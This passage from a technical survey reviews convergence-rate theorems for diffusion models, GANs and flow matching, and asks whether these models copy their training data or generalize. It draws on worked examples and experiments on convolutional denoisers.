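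The conversion compares a generator that uses the exact score with one that uses the learned score. Because both add fresh noise at every step, Girsanov's theorem bounds the KL divergence between their outputs by a constant times the summed squared score error. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a total variation error of order n^(-s/(d+2s)), which is the best possible rate for total variation.

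For W_1 this is not good enough. With d = 10, s = 1 and a trillion samples, the total variation argument gives an error of 0.1, but the wave estimator for smooth densities reaches 0.01. Oko and colleagues recover the missing factor in two steps. Once the variance has fallen to t, the rest of the process moves a picture by only about √t, so a score error at that stage misplaces mass by only about √t. And noise of variance t has erased all detail finer than √t, so about t^(-d/2) weights are enough to represent the score there. Fitting that many weights gives a squared error of about t^(-d/2)/n, and the contribution to W_1 is

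√t · √(t^(-d/2)/n) = n^(-1/2) · (1/√t)^(d/2 − 1)

This is the sampling error of the wave estimator, with 1/√t in place of the cut-off M. In the example, the finest useful scale is √t = 0.1, where the contribution is 0.01. Below that noise level, the score error and the remaining movement are both 0.1, and their product is again 0.01.

Oko and colleagues obtain a final rate of n^(-(1+s−δ)/(d+2s)) for any δ > 0, which is the minimax rate up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. They train a separate network for each of about log n ranges of noise, whereas real models normally use one network for all noise levels. They suggest, without proving it, that ordinary training may have a similar effect, partly because it sometimes gives more weight to high noise levels.

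If the data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace, the same theorem holds with k in place of d. The noisy data contain only Gaussian noise in the directions perpendicular to the subspace, so that part of the score has a known formula. Only the part along the subspace has to be estimated from the sample.

### GANs that generate smooth distributions

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, assume that each data point comes from applying an unknown map with smoothness s + 1 to a uniform random point from a k-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined. If the resulting distribution has a smooth density on a k-dimensional manifold, their GAN reaches the rate n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)) up to logarithmic factors, or n^(-1/2) where that is slower. Two earlier manifold estimators, described in the section on low-dimensional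 data, have the same exponent, but Stéphanovitch and colleagues consider them to require far too much computation in high dimension.

The proof bounds W_1 using D, the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any test function with s + 1 bounded derivatives. The discriminator therefore doesn't have to represent every Lipschitz function, and a sample estimates the averages of these much smoother functions more accurately. In general, W_1 can be much larger than D, because fine ripples in a density barely change the averages of very smooth functions. But if both distributions are smooth, their fine ripples are low, and W_1 is at most about D^((1+s)/(1+2s)). With k = 26 and s = 1, D is of order n^(-3/28), so W_1 is at most of order n^(-2/28), which is the minimax rate.

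This partly answers the objection of Arora, Ge and their co-authors that a discriminator of limited size can't tell the true distribution from a long list of training pictures. The generator here can't produce a long enough list, because a map with bounded derivatives can't jump between that many separate pictures. The theorem doesn't answer the objection for generators flexible enough to make those jumps.

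Stéphanovitch and colleagues also allow maps that fold or collapse parts of the cube, so the data can have corners, crossings or single points with positive probability. The rate stays the same, but the proof then needs a class of discriminators that nobody can compute.

### Curved sets and separate clusters

Tang and Yang found the minimax rate for unknown manifolds in 2022, and in 2024 they proved that diffusion models also adapt to unknown manifolds. The exponent in their bound depends on k, not d. However, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the constants grow exponentially with d, which makes the bound useless once d is of the order of log n, or about 21 for a billion samples. Later in 2024, Iskander Azangulov and two co-authors reduced the growth to a power of d.

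Zhang and colleagues prove the rate n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)), up to logarithmic factors, and analyze how the manifold's shape affects the network. When the noise is low, the score points from the noisy picture to the nearest point of the manifold, with a correction for curvature. When the noise is high, the score is a weighted sum of vectors pointing towards different pieces of the manifold. The number of weights in the network grows exponentially with k but only as a power of d.

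The power depends on how sharply the manifold bends, which the theorem measures by its reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A sphere's reach is its radius. The pictures of a white square sliding over a black background form a curve with a right-angled corner at every whole-pixel shift, and a point just inside a corner has two nearest points on the curve. The reach is therefore zero, so the theorem doesn't cover even this simple set of pictures.

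Photographs also fall into distinct kinds, with few pictures in between. If the data lay on a single connected manifold with a density bounded below by a positive constant, every path along the manifold from a picture of a dog to a picture of a bicycle would pass through intermediate pictures not much rarer than either. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) avoids this assumption. It places the data on m linear subspaces, each of dimension at most k. The distribution on each subspace can be any whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and it need not be smooth or have a density.

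Their estimator first finds the subspaces, for which a number of samples of order m²k · log n is enough. The score at a noisy picture x is then a weighted average of m simpler scores, one per subspace, where the weight is the probability that x came from that subspace. Along each subspace, the estimator uses the score of the blurred training points. It sets this part to zero wherever the blurred density is so low that few training points lie nearby. If generation stops at noise of size n^(-1/k), the W_1 error is at most

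C · d · m^(3/2) · n^(-1/k)

for k ≥ 2, again up to logarithmic factors. The score comes from a formula, however, and not from a neural network. Wu and Cai present it as a device for the proof and leave an extension to trained networks for later work. Their theorem therefore shows that generation by diffusion can reach the minimax rate for separate clusters, but not that training finds the required score.

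### Flow matching without fresh noise

In a diffusion model, fresh noise at every step blurs the difference between the learned path and the exact one. Flow matching has no such noise, and an early error can grow. Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, gives an example on the number line. Let the true velocity at x be λx, and let the learned velocity be too large by a constant ε. After one unit of time the two outputs differ by

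(ε/λ) · (e^λ − 1)

With λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is 2.2. In general, the standard bound multiplies the error in the velocity by an exponential of the velocity's steepness, and the velocity can become arbitrarily steep near the end of the path.

The first results dealt with the steepness of the velocity in different ways. In 2025 Kunkel and Mathias Trabs proved that flow matching attains the minimax rate for smooth densities, but they compensated for the steepness with networks so large that Kunkel later judged the setting not to match practice. Kunkel then identified data and noise schedules for which the steepness stays bounded, and obtained a rate with much smaller networks. In 2026 Kumar and colleagues treated smooth densities on manifolds of positive reach. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the W_2 bound in that work requires the learned velocity to have bounded steepness and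 falls short of the minimax rate.

In October 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues removed the steepness condition by adding fresh noise during generation and correcting the velocity for it. With the exact velocity, the distribution at each time is the same as without the noise. Because of the added noise, Girsanov's theorem applies, as it does to diffusion models.

### Bounds that pass through the training sample

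The same paper also does without smoothness and densities. It compares the trained network not with the velocity for the true distribution, but with the velocity for the training sample. For straight paths this has an explicit formula,

(x̄ − x) / (1 − t)

where x̄ is an average of the training pictures X_i that gives most weight to those for which t · X_i is close to x. The triangle inequality then splits the error:

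W_1(model, μ) ≤ W_1(model, μ_n) + W_1(μ_n, μ)

The second term is the error of the empirical distribution. In the proof, the network, the number of steps and the stopping time are chosen so that the first term is no larger than the second.

For every k′ above the upper Wasserstein dimension of the data, the resulting W_1 error is, with probability at least 1 − ξ, at most a constant times

n^(-1/k′) + √(log(1/ξ)/n)

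The data can follow any distribution on the cube, including one supported on a fractal or on many separate clusters. On regular k-dimensional sets with k ≥ 3, the rate matches the lower bound up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

The same three researchers, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, had already proved a similar theorem for diffusion models in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026). It also covers unbounded data if the average of ‖x‖^q is finite for some q > 2, though heavier tails can raise the relevant dimension. The bound is again the error of the empirical distribution plus terms for the network, the step size and the noise at either end of the process.

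They call it the sharpest known bound for diffusion models, which is true only where smoothness does not help. If the density is smooth on a k-dimensional manifold, the rate n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)) is faster whenever k exceeds 2.

These two theorems are general, but their proofs compare the model with the training sample, so they can't show that the model does any better than the sample. A program that only returned training pictures would satisfy the same bound.

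The table lists the results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. δ is any positive number, k is at least 3, and k′ is any number above k. In the last two rows, k is the Wasserstein dimension.

| Model | What the theorem assumes about the data | Rate in W_1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Smooth density on the cube, between two positive constants | n^(-(1+s−δ)/(d+2s)) | Oko and colleagues |
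| Diffusion | The same on a k-dimensional linear subspace | n^(-(1+s−δ)/(k+2s)) | Oko and colleagues |
| GAN | Smooth density on a k-dimensional manifold | n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)) | Stéphanovitch and colleagues |
| Diffusion | Smooth density on a k-dimensional manifold | Exponent depends on k, not d | Tang and Yang, 2024 |
| Diffusion | Smooth density on a manifold of positive reach | n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)) | Zhang and colleagues |
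| Diffusion, score from a formula | Light tails on several k-dimensional subspaces | n^(-1/k) | Wu and Cai |
| Flow matching | Smooth density | Minimax rate | Kunkel and Trabs, 2025 |
| Flow matching | Smooth density on a manifold of positive reach | Slower than minimax (in W_2) | Kumar and colleagues, 2026 |
| Diffusion | A finite moment of some order above 2 | n^(-1/k′) | Chakraborty and colleagues |
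| Flow matching | Any distribution on the cube | n^(-1/k′) | Chakraborty and colleagues |

### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems about trained networks define the estimator as the network with the lowest possible training loss in a stated class. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, is not guaranteed to find that network because the loss has many local minima. The assumption is stronger for a GAN, since the generator has to be the best one against the best discriminator. Oko and colleagues also limit the number of non-zero weights without fixing their positions, so an exact search would have to consider every possible placement. None of the 2026 papers removes the assumption that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Both papers by Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett leave the error of the training procedure open.

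The theorem of Oko and colleagues also assumes a network of size n^(d/(d+2s)), which requires knowing s. For 32 by 32 colour images with s = 1, this size is almost exactly n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stéphanovitch and colleagues likewise need to know s to choose their generators.

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't require knowing s, but its networks are enormous. For flow matching with straight paths and W_1, the number of weights in their theorem grows like n^((17d+50)/k′). With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and k′ = 26, this gives about 10^9,447 weights, and generation takes about a billion steps. Their experiment uses 100 steps and the ordinary sampler, which adds no fresh noise, and the theorem doesn't cover this setup.

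Most of this size comes from the method of proof. The velocity the network has to represent is given by a formula in the training pictures, which take only about 150 million numbers to store. The proof doesn't use this formula, only a bound on how fast the velocity changes, so it has to cover a d-dimensional box with tiny cells. Chakraborty and colleagues expect that a proof using the formula would need smaller networks.

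Constants are a weak point even where the exponent is good. In one lemma by Oko and colleagues, the lower bound on the noisy density contains exp(−d²/2), which is about 10^(-2,000,000) at d = 3,072. Using exp(−d/2) would be enough at that step, but that is still about 10^(-667). Zhang and colleagues reduce the growth of the network size from exponential in d to a power of d. Wu and Cai go furthest, with a factor in the error that is only linear in d, and they suspect that even this linear factor comes from the proof.

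Wu and Cai's bound is still far from useful for images. With m = 10 clusters, d = 3,072 and k = 26, and assuming that C is 1 and there are no logarithmic factors, the bound falls below the diameter of the cube, the largest possible error, only when n exceeds about 10^84.

The diffusion theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues has a different limitation, because its constant and the sample size from which it applies may depend on the distribution. So it describes how the error shrinks for each distribution separately, whereas the minimax risk concerns the worst distribution at each n.

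Photographs violate the assumption of a lower bound on the density more plainly than any other. As we saw in discussing local structure, a density on the whole cube that fits colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels would have to vary by a factor of at least about 10^48. Oko and colleagues also assume that the density has bounded derivatives of every order near the faces of the cube, in a strip of width about n^(-1/(d+2s)). This strip is thin in low dimension with many samples. But at d = 3,072, with s = 1 and a billion samples, its width is about 0.993, while the distance from the cube's centre to each face is 1, so the condition covers practically the whole cube.

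The 2026 papers have made the most progress on this premise. Wu and Cai's result needs no lower bound on the density, and neither do the two theorems whose proofs go through the training sample. All three also drop the smoothness assumption, and so lose the faster rate that smoothness allows.

### Matching the lower bound

Several of these papers say that their models avoid or break the curse of dimensionality. Their theorems show that the error shrinks at a rate set by k, or by s and k, when the data belong to a class in which every estimator faces a lower bound with the same exponent. No theorem could show a model doing better than the lower bound for its class, since the bound covers every estimator. If a trained model has a small W_1 error on photographs after seeing far fewer samples than the bound for a class requires, the distribution of photographs is not among the hard ones in that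 class, so the model's architecture can't be the whole explanation.

The rates also don't distinguish between the models. For a smooth density on a k-dimensional manifold, GANs and diffusion models have the same exponent as the manifold estimators that take too much computation to run. On the cube with s ≤ 1, adding Gaussian noise of the right width to the training pictures also gives the same exponent as these models, without any training. If one of these methods produces better pictures than another, the reason must be the constants, the training, or some property of pictures that the classes of distributions leave out.

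## Copying the training data as a good estimator

If we assume nothing about the distribution, the empirical distribution is rate-optimal, so a program that outputs a randomly chosen training image each time attains the best possible W_1 rate. A theorem that a trained model attains this rate is therefore no evidence that the model can produce new images.

### Two models with the same error

Suppose the pictures of some subject fill a set of dimension 3 and diameter 1, and we have n = 1,000,000 of them for training. Ignoring constants, the empirical distribution has an error of n^(-1/3) = 0.01.

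The first model only replays the training pictures. The second draws a new picture from the true distribution each time but shifts it by a distance of 0.01. Moving every shifted picture back is a transport plan with an average distance of 0.01, so the second model's W_1 error is also at most 0.01. The two models have about the same W_1 error, but a batch of about 1,200 pictures from the first contains an exact repeat half of the time, whereas the second never repeats a picture.

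The error E[W_1(μ̂(X_1, …, X_n), μ)] doesn't capture the difference because it measures only how far the estimate is from the true distribution, not how far the outputs are from the training pictures.

A perfect model draws fresh pictures from the true distribution and has zero W_1 error, so W_1 does separate it from the replaying program. But no rule can turn n samples into a perfect model for every distribution, as the lists of random corners show.

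### The score that minimizes the training loss

In diffusion training, the exact optimum is the replaying program. With noise of variance t, the network's best guess of the clean picture behind a noisy picture x is a weighted average of the training pictures:

x̄ = Σ_i w_i · X_i, where w_i is proportional to exp(−‖x − X_i‖²/(2t)) and the weights add up to 1

The score that goes with this guess is (x̄ − x)/t.

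If the training points are 0 and 1 and a noisy value is 0.6, the best guess of the original point depends on the noise variance t. The guess is 0.52 at t = 1, which is close to the midpoint. It rises to 0.73 at t = 0.1 and 0.99995 at t = 0.01. As the noise shrinks, the guess moves to the nearest training point.

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, give a short argument that reversing the noising process with the score of the noised training set reproduces the noised training set at every noise level, and therefore the training set itself at noise level zero. Starting from pure Gaussian noise, as practical models do, changes little. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any novelty in a diffusion model's output comes from a failure to optimize the training objective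 perfectly. Yang and E (2021) point out in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* that GANs have the same optimum.

A network that learned the true distribution exactly would have a higher training loss than one that copies the training data. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap at each noise level equals the average squared difference between the two scores, taken over noisy training pictures. Suppose the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Under the true distribution, the best guess of the clean picture has a squared error of t/(1 + t) per coordinate, or 0.2 at t = 0.25. The copying network's error is close to zero, because in high dimension every other training picture is much too far away to have produced the noisy picture x.

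Increasing the training set to any realistic size doesn't close the gap. For data in well-separated clusters, the gap at low noise is at least of order d/t as long as log n is at most of order d, so the sample size n can be exponential in d.

### A guarantee that copying also meets

*Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (De Bortoli, 2022) proves an early W_1 bound for diffusion models. The bound assumes only that the data lie in a bounded set, so the target can be a finite list of pictures. If the data have Minkowski dimension k, the expected error is at most a numerical error plus a constant times n^(-1/k′), for any k′ above k.

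The proof first treats the empirical distribution μ_n as the target and bounds the model's distance from it. The triangle inequality then adds W_1(μ_n, μ), which De Bortoli bounds using the theorem of Weed and Bach. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett prove their later theorems the same way.

De Bortoli's theorem also assumes that the network's score differs from the empirical score by at most M(1 + ‖x‖), divided by the noise variance, at every point x. For a numerical error of order η, M can be at most e^(-κ/η²) · η^5, where κ is at least the squared diameter of the data set. With diameter 1 and η = 0.03, M has to be below about 10^(-490). A network that accurate is practically identical to the empirical score, so its sampler returns training images with a little noise added.

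A power of η can replace the exponential if the score doesn't change too steeply. But this condition fails for any list of two or more pictures, because the score midway between two of them changes more steeply as the noise shrinks.

De Bortoli reads the result as showing that diffusion models exploit the low dimension of the data, and adds that the result does not measure how far their samples differ from the training set. The replaying program exploits the low dimension equally well, because the dimension k enters the bound only through the empirical distribution. The same is true of every guarantee of order n^(-1/k) that assumes no smoothness, including Wu and Cai's bound for separate clusters.

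### Smoothness makes copying worse

If the density is smooth on a k-dimensional set with k ≥ 3, the best estimators reach n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)), and no distribution on n points does better than order n^(-1/k). A model with the faster rate can't be replaying its training set. By the triangle inequality,

W_1(model, μ_n) ≥ W_1(μ_n, μ) − W_1(model, μ)

In the earlier example with d = 10, s = 1 and a trillion samples, the error is 0.063 for the empirical distribution and 0.01 for the best estimator, ignoring constants. The best estimator is therefore at least 0.053 away from the empirical distribution.

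This rules out a model that always copies, but not one that sometimes does. If a model copies a training picture with probability p and otherwise draws from the best estimator, its error is at most 0.063p + 0.01(1 − p). When 1% of its outputs are copies, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.0105. Even when one output in six is a copy, the bound less than doubles, and a factor of two makes no difference in a theorem about rates.

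Lyu and colleagues show that a small change, with no further training, turns the copying sampler into a better estimator. They run it with the exact empirical score, stop when the noise has variance h², and replace the noisy picture x with the weighted average x̄. For data on a curved k-dimensional surface without edges, with a density that has two derivatives and lies between two positive constants, the W_1 error is of order n^(-2/(k+4)), up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 5, the error shrinks faster than it does with copying. At k = 26, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as many pictures, compared with 67 million times as many for copying.

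The method works because h is about n^(-1/(k+4)), which is wider than the gaps between training pictures, so each output blends about n^(4/(k+4)) of them. A blend of points on a curved surface lies about h² off the surface, and the final error is of the same order. With a million pictures and k = 26, ignoring constants, an output would blend about six training pictures from a region 0.63 times as wide as the whole set. Blending six photographs that different would produce a multiple exposure. The better rate helps only when the sample is dense enough for neighbouring pictures to be nearly alike.

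A model can also approach an easier target than the true distribution. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a 2026 result by Shen and colleagues for models with roughly learned scores. Such a model approaches a distribution on the same surface as the true distribution at a rate close to n^(-1/2), but the density it approaches is only comparable to the true density. The model could therefore make convincing pictures of every kind in the wrong proportions, and its W_1 distance from the true distribution need not go to zero.

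### Few samples in many dimensions

A rate-optimal estimator can still be inaccurate. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2025) considers mixtures of Gaussian clusters as the dimension d grows. If the sample size n grows as fast as d^d, the W_2 distance between the true and empirical distributions goes to zero, and copying the training data is as good as generalizing. If n grows only like a power of d, the distance stays above a positive constant. So at realistic sample sizes, a program that replays the training data is a bad model of such data.

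This alone doesn't show that a better model is possible, because every estimator's worst-case error over all distributions on the cube also stays above √d/32 until n is exponential in d. There is room for improvement, but only for an estimator that uses information about μ beyond the samples. Buchanan and colleagues supply such information by giving the denoiser the exact form it would have for a mixture of M Gaussian clusters. If μ has K clusters, M = K is enough to represent it, and M = n is enough to copy every training picture.

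Between these sizes, a denoiser can copy M of the n training pictures. Measure its training loss by the excess over the full copying score, and let each cluster have variance 1 per coordinate:

| Denoiser | Excess training loss at noise variance t |
|---|---|
| The true distribution | d · t/(1 + t) |
| Copies of M training pictures | between 1 and 2 times d · (1 − M/n) |

Copying has a lower loss than the true distribution once M is large enough. At t = 1, for example, the true distribution has an excess of d/2, so the crossover is somewhere between M = n/2 and M = 3n/4. The real loss averages over noise levels, but the crossover is still proportional to n.

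Buchanan and colleagues conjecture that trained denoisers copy the training data if and only if copying has the lower loss. On synthetic data, denoisers of this form began to copy at M ≈ 0.8n. The experimenters fitted the weights of the noise levels to the results, so the experiment tests only whether this threshold is proportional to n. The conjecture compares just two candidates. It predicts when a model will stop generalizing but does not bound the model's accuracy before then.

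*Provable Separations* reaches a similar conclusion for general neural networks. A compact network can represent the true score of a smooth density, while the size needed to imitate the empirical score grows with n. A network too small to copy the training data has to produce a different distribution, and these results leave open how close that distribution is to the true one when the density isn't smooth.

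Stopping the training early can have the same effect as a small network. Yang and E measure the error in W_2 because any estimate close to the empirical distribution has a large W_2 error in high dimension. Their simplified GAN has no generator. It adjusts a density directly, against discriminators from a kernel class. After training for a time τ, and ignoring logarithms, the error is at most of order

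√d · (A/√τ + τ/√n)

where A measures how far the true density is from the starting one, in the norm of the kernel class. The first term is what remains to be learned, and the second is the damage from fitting the sample too closely. Stopping at τ ≈ n^(1/3) gives an error of order n^(-1/6) for every d. If training continues forever, the model converges to the empirical distribution.

The curse of dimensionality now enters the bound through A. Yang and E describe the requirement that A be finite as weak, since densities that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to any other. But a finite A can still be huge, and for some densities it must be at least exponential in d, because the bound would contradict the minimax lower bound if A were moderate for every density.

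### Requiring distance from the training set

One can also require a generator to stay away from its training data. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, ask how far a good model can be from the empirical distribution μ_n. If μ_n and a rate-optimal generator are both within order n^(-1/k) of the true distribution, they can be at most order n^(-1/k) apart.

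Their generator g reaches this distance. It maps uniform random points in a k-dimensional cube to pictures, and a second map h has to recover the random point from the picture. Suppose h stretches distances by at most a factor L. Applying h to the generator's outputs gives back the uniform distribution on the cube, and applying it to the n training pictures gives n points in the cube. By the volume argument, n points can't imitate a cube, so

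average distance from an output to the nearest training picture ≥ 1 / (2L · (1 + (2Vn)^(1/k)))

where V is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. For k = 26, a million pictures and L = 1, the bound is 0.22, about 4% of the cube's diameter.

If the true distribution is itself the image of such a cube under a map that neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much, the generator also has the optimal error of order n^(-1/k). So a model can avoid copying and still achieve this rate, but its guarantee is no better than the copying program's. The assumption also excludes photographs in separate clusters, because a continuous map sends a cube to a connected set. The bound is on the average distance, so a few outputs can still be near copies.

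The recovery requirement is hard to impose exactly, so Vardanyan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss of a Wasserstein GAN. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty did not reduce image quality. It also did not make the images more novel, because the ordinary GAN was not copying the training data.

*Transport Novelty Distance* (2025) instead changes the measure of error for models that propose new materials. Unlike the ordinary Wasserstein distance to the training set, the modified distance penalizes outputs closer than a threshold τ to their matched training examples, and is smallest when they are about τ away. The paper chooses τ by splitting the training data in two and measuring how far apart matched examples from the two parts are.

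### The noise level at which copying begins

Even with the exact empirical score, generation starts moving toward a particular training picture only partway through. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculate when this happens and divide generation into three stages. At first the picture is pure noise. Then its broad class, such as horse or car, is determined. Later, at a point they call collapse, the process settles on one training picture.

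A volume count gives the noise level at collapse. Let the data have d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance σ². With added noise of variance t, the true distribution fills a region with a volume proportional to (σ² + t)^(d/2). The noised training set consists of n balls, each with a volume proportional to t^(d/2). While the noise is high, the balls overlap and cover the region, and the empirical score is close to the true one. Once their total volume is less than that of the region, they separate, and a noisy picture inside one ball returns to its centre. The two volumes are equal when

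t = σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1)

| d | Noise at collapse, 50,000 pictures | Noise at collapse, a billion pictures | Pictures needed to delay collapse until the noise is σ/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36σ | 0.13σ | 10^10 |
| 26 | 0.88σ | 0.50σ | 10^26 |
| 3,072 | 12σ | 8.6σ | 10^3,079 |

With d = 3,072 and 50,000 pictures, the sampler has already settled on a training picture when the noise's standard deviation per coordinate, √t, is still 12 times the data's, σ. The number of pictures needed to delay this collapse until the noise falls to a fixed fraction of σ is exponential in d.

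Stopping just before collapse avoids copies but leaves the picture noisy. For large n, the remaining noise is about σ · n^(-1/d) per coordinate, the same order as the gaps between training pictures, so the W_1 error is of the same order as the error of copying. Lyu and colleagues stop earlier than this and rely on smoothness to remove the noise.

For other data, Biroli and colleagues replace the Gaussian volume with one computed from the entropy of the noised distribution. They describe their derivations as having the "level of rigor of theoretical physics". The predicted noise levels agreed with those they measured in networks trained on 200 to 2,000 images, sets small enough for the networks to learn something close to the exact score. They think models avoid collapse in practice because the learned scores are smoother than the exact one and there is enough training data. They also warn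 that too much smoothing early in generation could make the model produce classes in the wrong proportions.

Two papers extend the analysis to other models. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that n^(2/d) also governs collapse when a model generates two coupled kinds of data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that models of data with binary coordinates go through the same three stages.

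### Low dimension and restricted networks

*Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that for data on a k-dimensional set, the number of samples needed to delay collapse to a given noise level grows like e^k, with k in place of d. The volume count explains this when the set is flat. Noise perpendicular to the set enlarges the balls and the region by the same factor, so only the k directions along the set matter. The table's row for d = 26 therefore also describes 26-dimensional data on a flat set in a much larger space. With a billion pictures, collapse then comes far later than at d = 3,072, but still when the noise level is half the spread of the data.

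The other extension replaces the exact empirical score with a random-feature network, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. George and Macris (2026), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, report that earlier work showed such a network needs a number of samples proportional to d, not exponential in it. They combine the network with low-dimensional data and find that the number is proportional to k if the data set is nearly flat. The advantage shrinks as the set becomes more curved.

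These counts are for learning the score to a given accuracy, in a limit where n, d, k and the network's width grow in proportion. The proof uses only the means and covariances of the data, which are far easier to estimate than a whole distribution. Such a restricted network can avoid copying with few samples, but the theorem does not bound the W_1 distance between its output distribution and the true one.

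## What trained image models show

Diffusion models that learn from tens of thousands of photographs generate new and convincing ones. The minimax lower bounds can seem to rule this out, by the following argument:

1. Images have thousands of coordinates. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.
2. We assume nothing about the distribution of photographs, so the lower bound for all distributions on the cube applies to them.
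3. A good generator must be close to the true distribution in W_1, with distances measured between pixel values.
4. Training sets are far smaller than the bound demands. At d = 3,072, no estimator can guarantee an error below 1.73 with fewer than about 10^166 images.

Therefore no model can learn to generate good images from the data that exist.

The counts of coordinates and images are correct. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and no archive has close to 10^166 images. Models still generate good images, so the mistake must be either assuming nothing about photographs or requiring a small W_1 error.

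Photographs are not the worst case for the bound. Brightness values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a program that always returns the same flat picture in the average colour has a W_1 error of at most about 0.25 · √3072 ≈ 14. With a billion images, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least 18.2 over all distributions on the cube. An error below this bound therefore doesn't show that a model generates good pictures.

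A stronger version of the argument assumes that photographs lie near a k-dimensional set. Even at the lowest estimate of k for ImageNet, the worst-case error shrinks very slowly as the training set grows. If trained models do much better, they must exploit something more specific than low dimension.

### Two networks and two sets of faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Each network was a U-Net, a common convolutional design for images, with 7.6 million parameters. The two networks in a pair trained on non-overlapping sets of N images. The researchers then started both networks from the same random noise and compared the results.

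| N | What the two networks generate |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of images from their own training sets |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training image, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same image as each other, unlike any in either training set |

At 100,000 images, the networks also removed noise equally well from training images and from new ones.

This could not happen with the hard distributions behind the lower bound, where the images in a sample do not help predict those outside it. Faces outside the sample must therefore resemble those inside it in ways that a network can learn.

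The experiment also shows that the two learned distributions are close to each other in W_1, because pairing the images that start from the same noise is a transport plan between them. It doesn't show that either is close to the distribution of faces. If the learned distributions were a distance d apart, the triangle inequality would imply that at least one of them was d/2 or more from the distribution of faces. But they can be close to each other and both far from it, as two programs that always return the grey image would be, whatever their training.

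Agreement between the networks shows that the estimate has low variance, meaning that it hardly depends on which images are in the sample. It doesn't reveal the bias, which is the error that the networks share. Kadkhodaie and colleagues draw this distinction and note that convincing images don't guarantee low bias.

### Patterns that follow the edges

Two networks can agree after seeing different images only if the architecture and the training method strongly favour some functions over others. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. To find out what it is here, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how a trained network removes noise from a picture y. Their networks contain no additive constants, and the output can then be written exactly as

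f(y) = Σ_k λ_k · ⟨y, e_k⟩ · e_k

The network splits the noisy picture y into patterns e_k, multiplies each by a factor λ_k, and adds the results. Both the patterns and the factors depend on y. If a pattern has strength c in the clean picture and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best factor is c²/(c² + σ²). A pattern three times as strong as the noise keeps 90% of its strength, and one a third as strong keeps 10%. This works well when a few patterns make up most of the picture.

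In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and through its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, and they propose that convolutional networks favour such a basis whatever data they are trained on. This preference would then serve the same purpose as a smoothness assumption in the theorems, as a restriction that does not have to be learned from the data.

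The tests of this idea used artificial pictures, which in the first test consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are nearly optimal for such pictures. The network's error fell with the noise level at the best possible rate.

The next test used pictures of a disk whose position, size and two brightness levels varied, so the set was five-dimensional. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and discards the rest, with an error of 5σ². The network kept those five, along with waves at the disk's edge and in the background. It kept more of these waves as the noise fell, and its error shrank more slowly than σ². So even after training on 100,000 examples, the network did not fully exploit the images' intrinsic dimension of 5.

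Dimension alone can't easily explain the results of another experiment, in which Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face by the same random permutation. This leaves every distance between two images unchanged, and so also the intrinsic dimension, the smoothness of the density and the minimax risk. The networks nevertheless did much worse on the shuffled faces. They must therefore rely on the relationship between neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which the theorems about dimension and smoothness never use.

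Harmonic patterns may be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the account for U-Nets but finds that transformers, the other main architecture for diffusion models, do not appear to produce harmonic patterns.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, predict individual images with a theory that starts from two properties of convolutional networks. At each step of generation, each output pixel depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and the network applies the same computation at every position (equivariance).

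The function with the lowest training loss among those that have both properties estimates each pixel separately. Each estimate is a weighted average, as in the copying score, but it averages the central pixels of training patches instead of whole pictures. The weights depend on the distance between each patch and the noisy window, and the patches can come from any position in any training picture.

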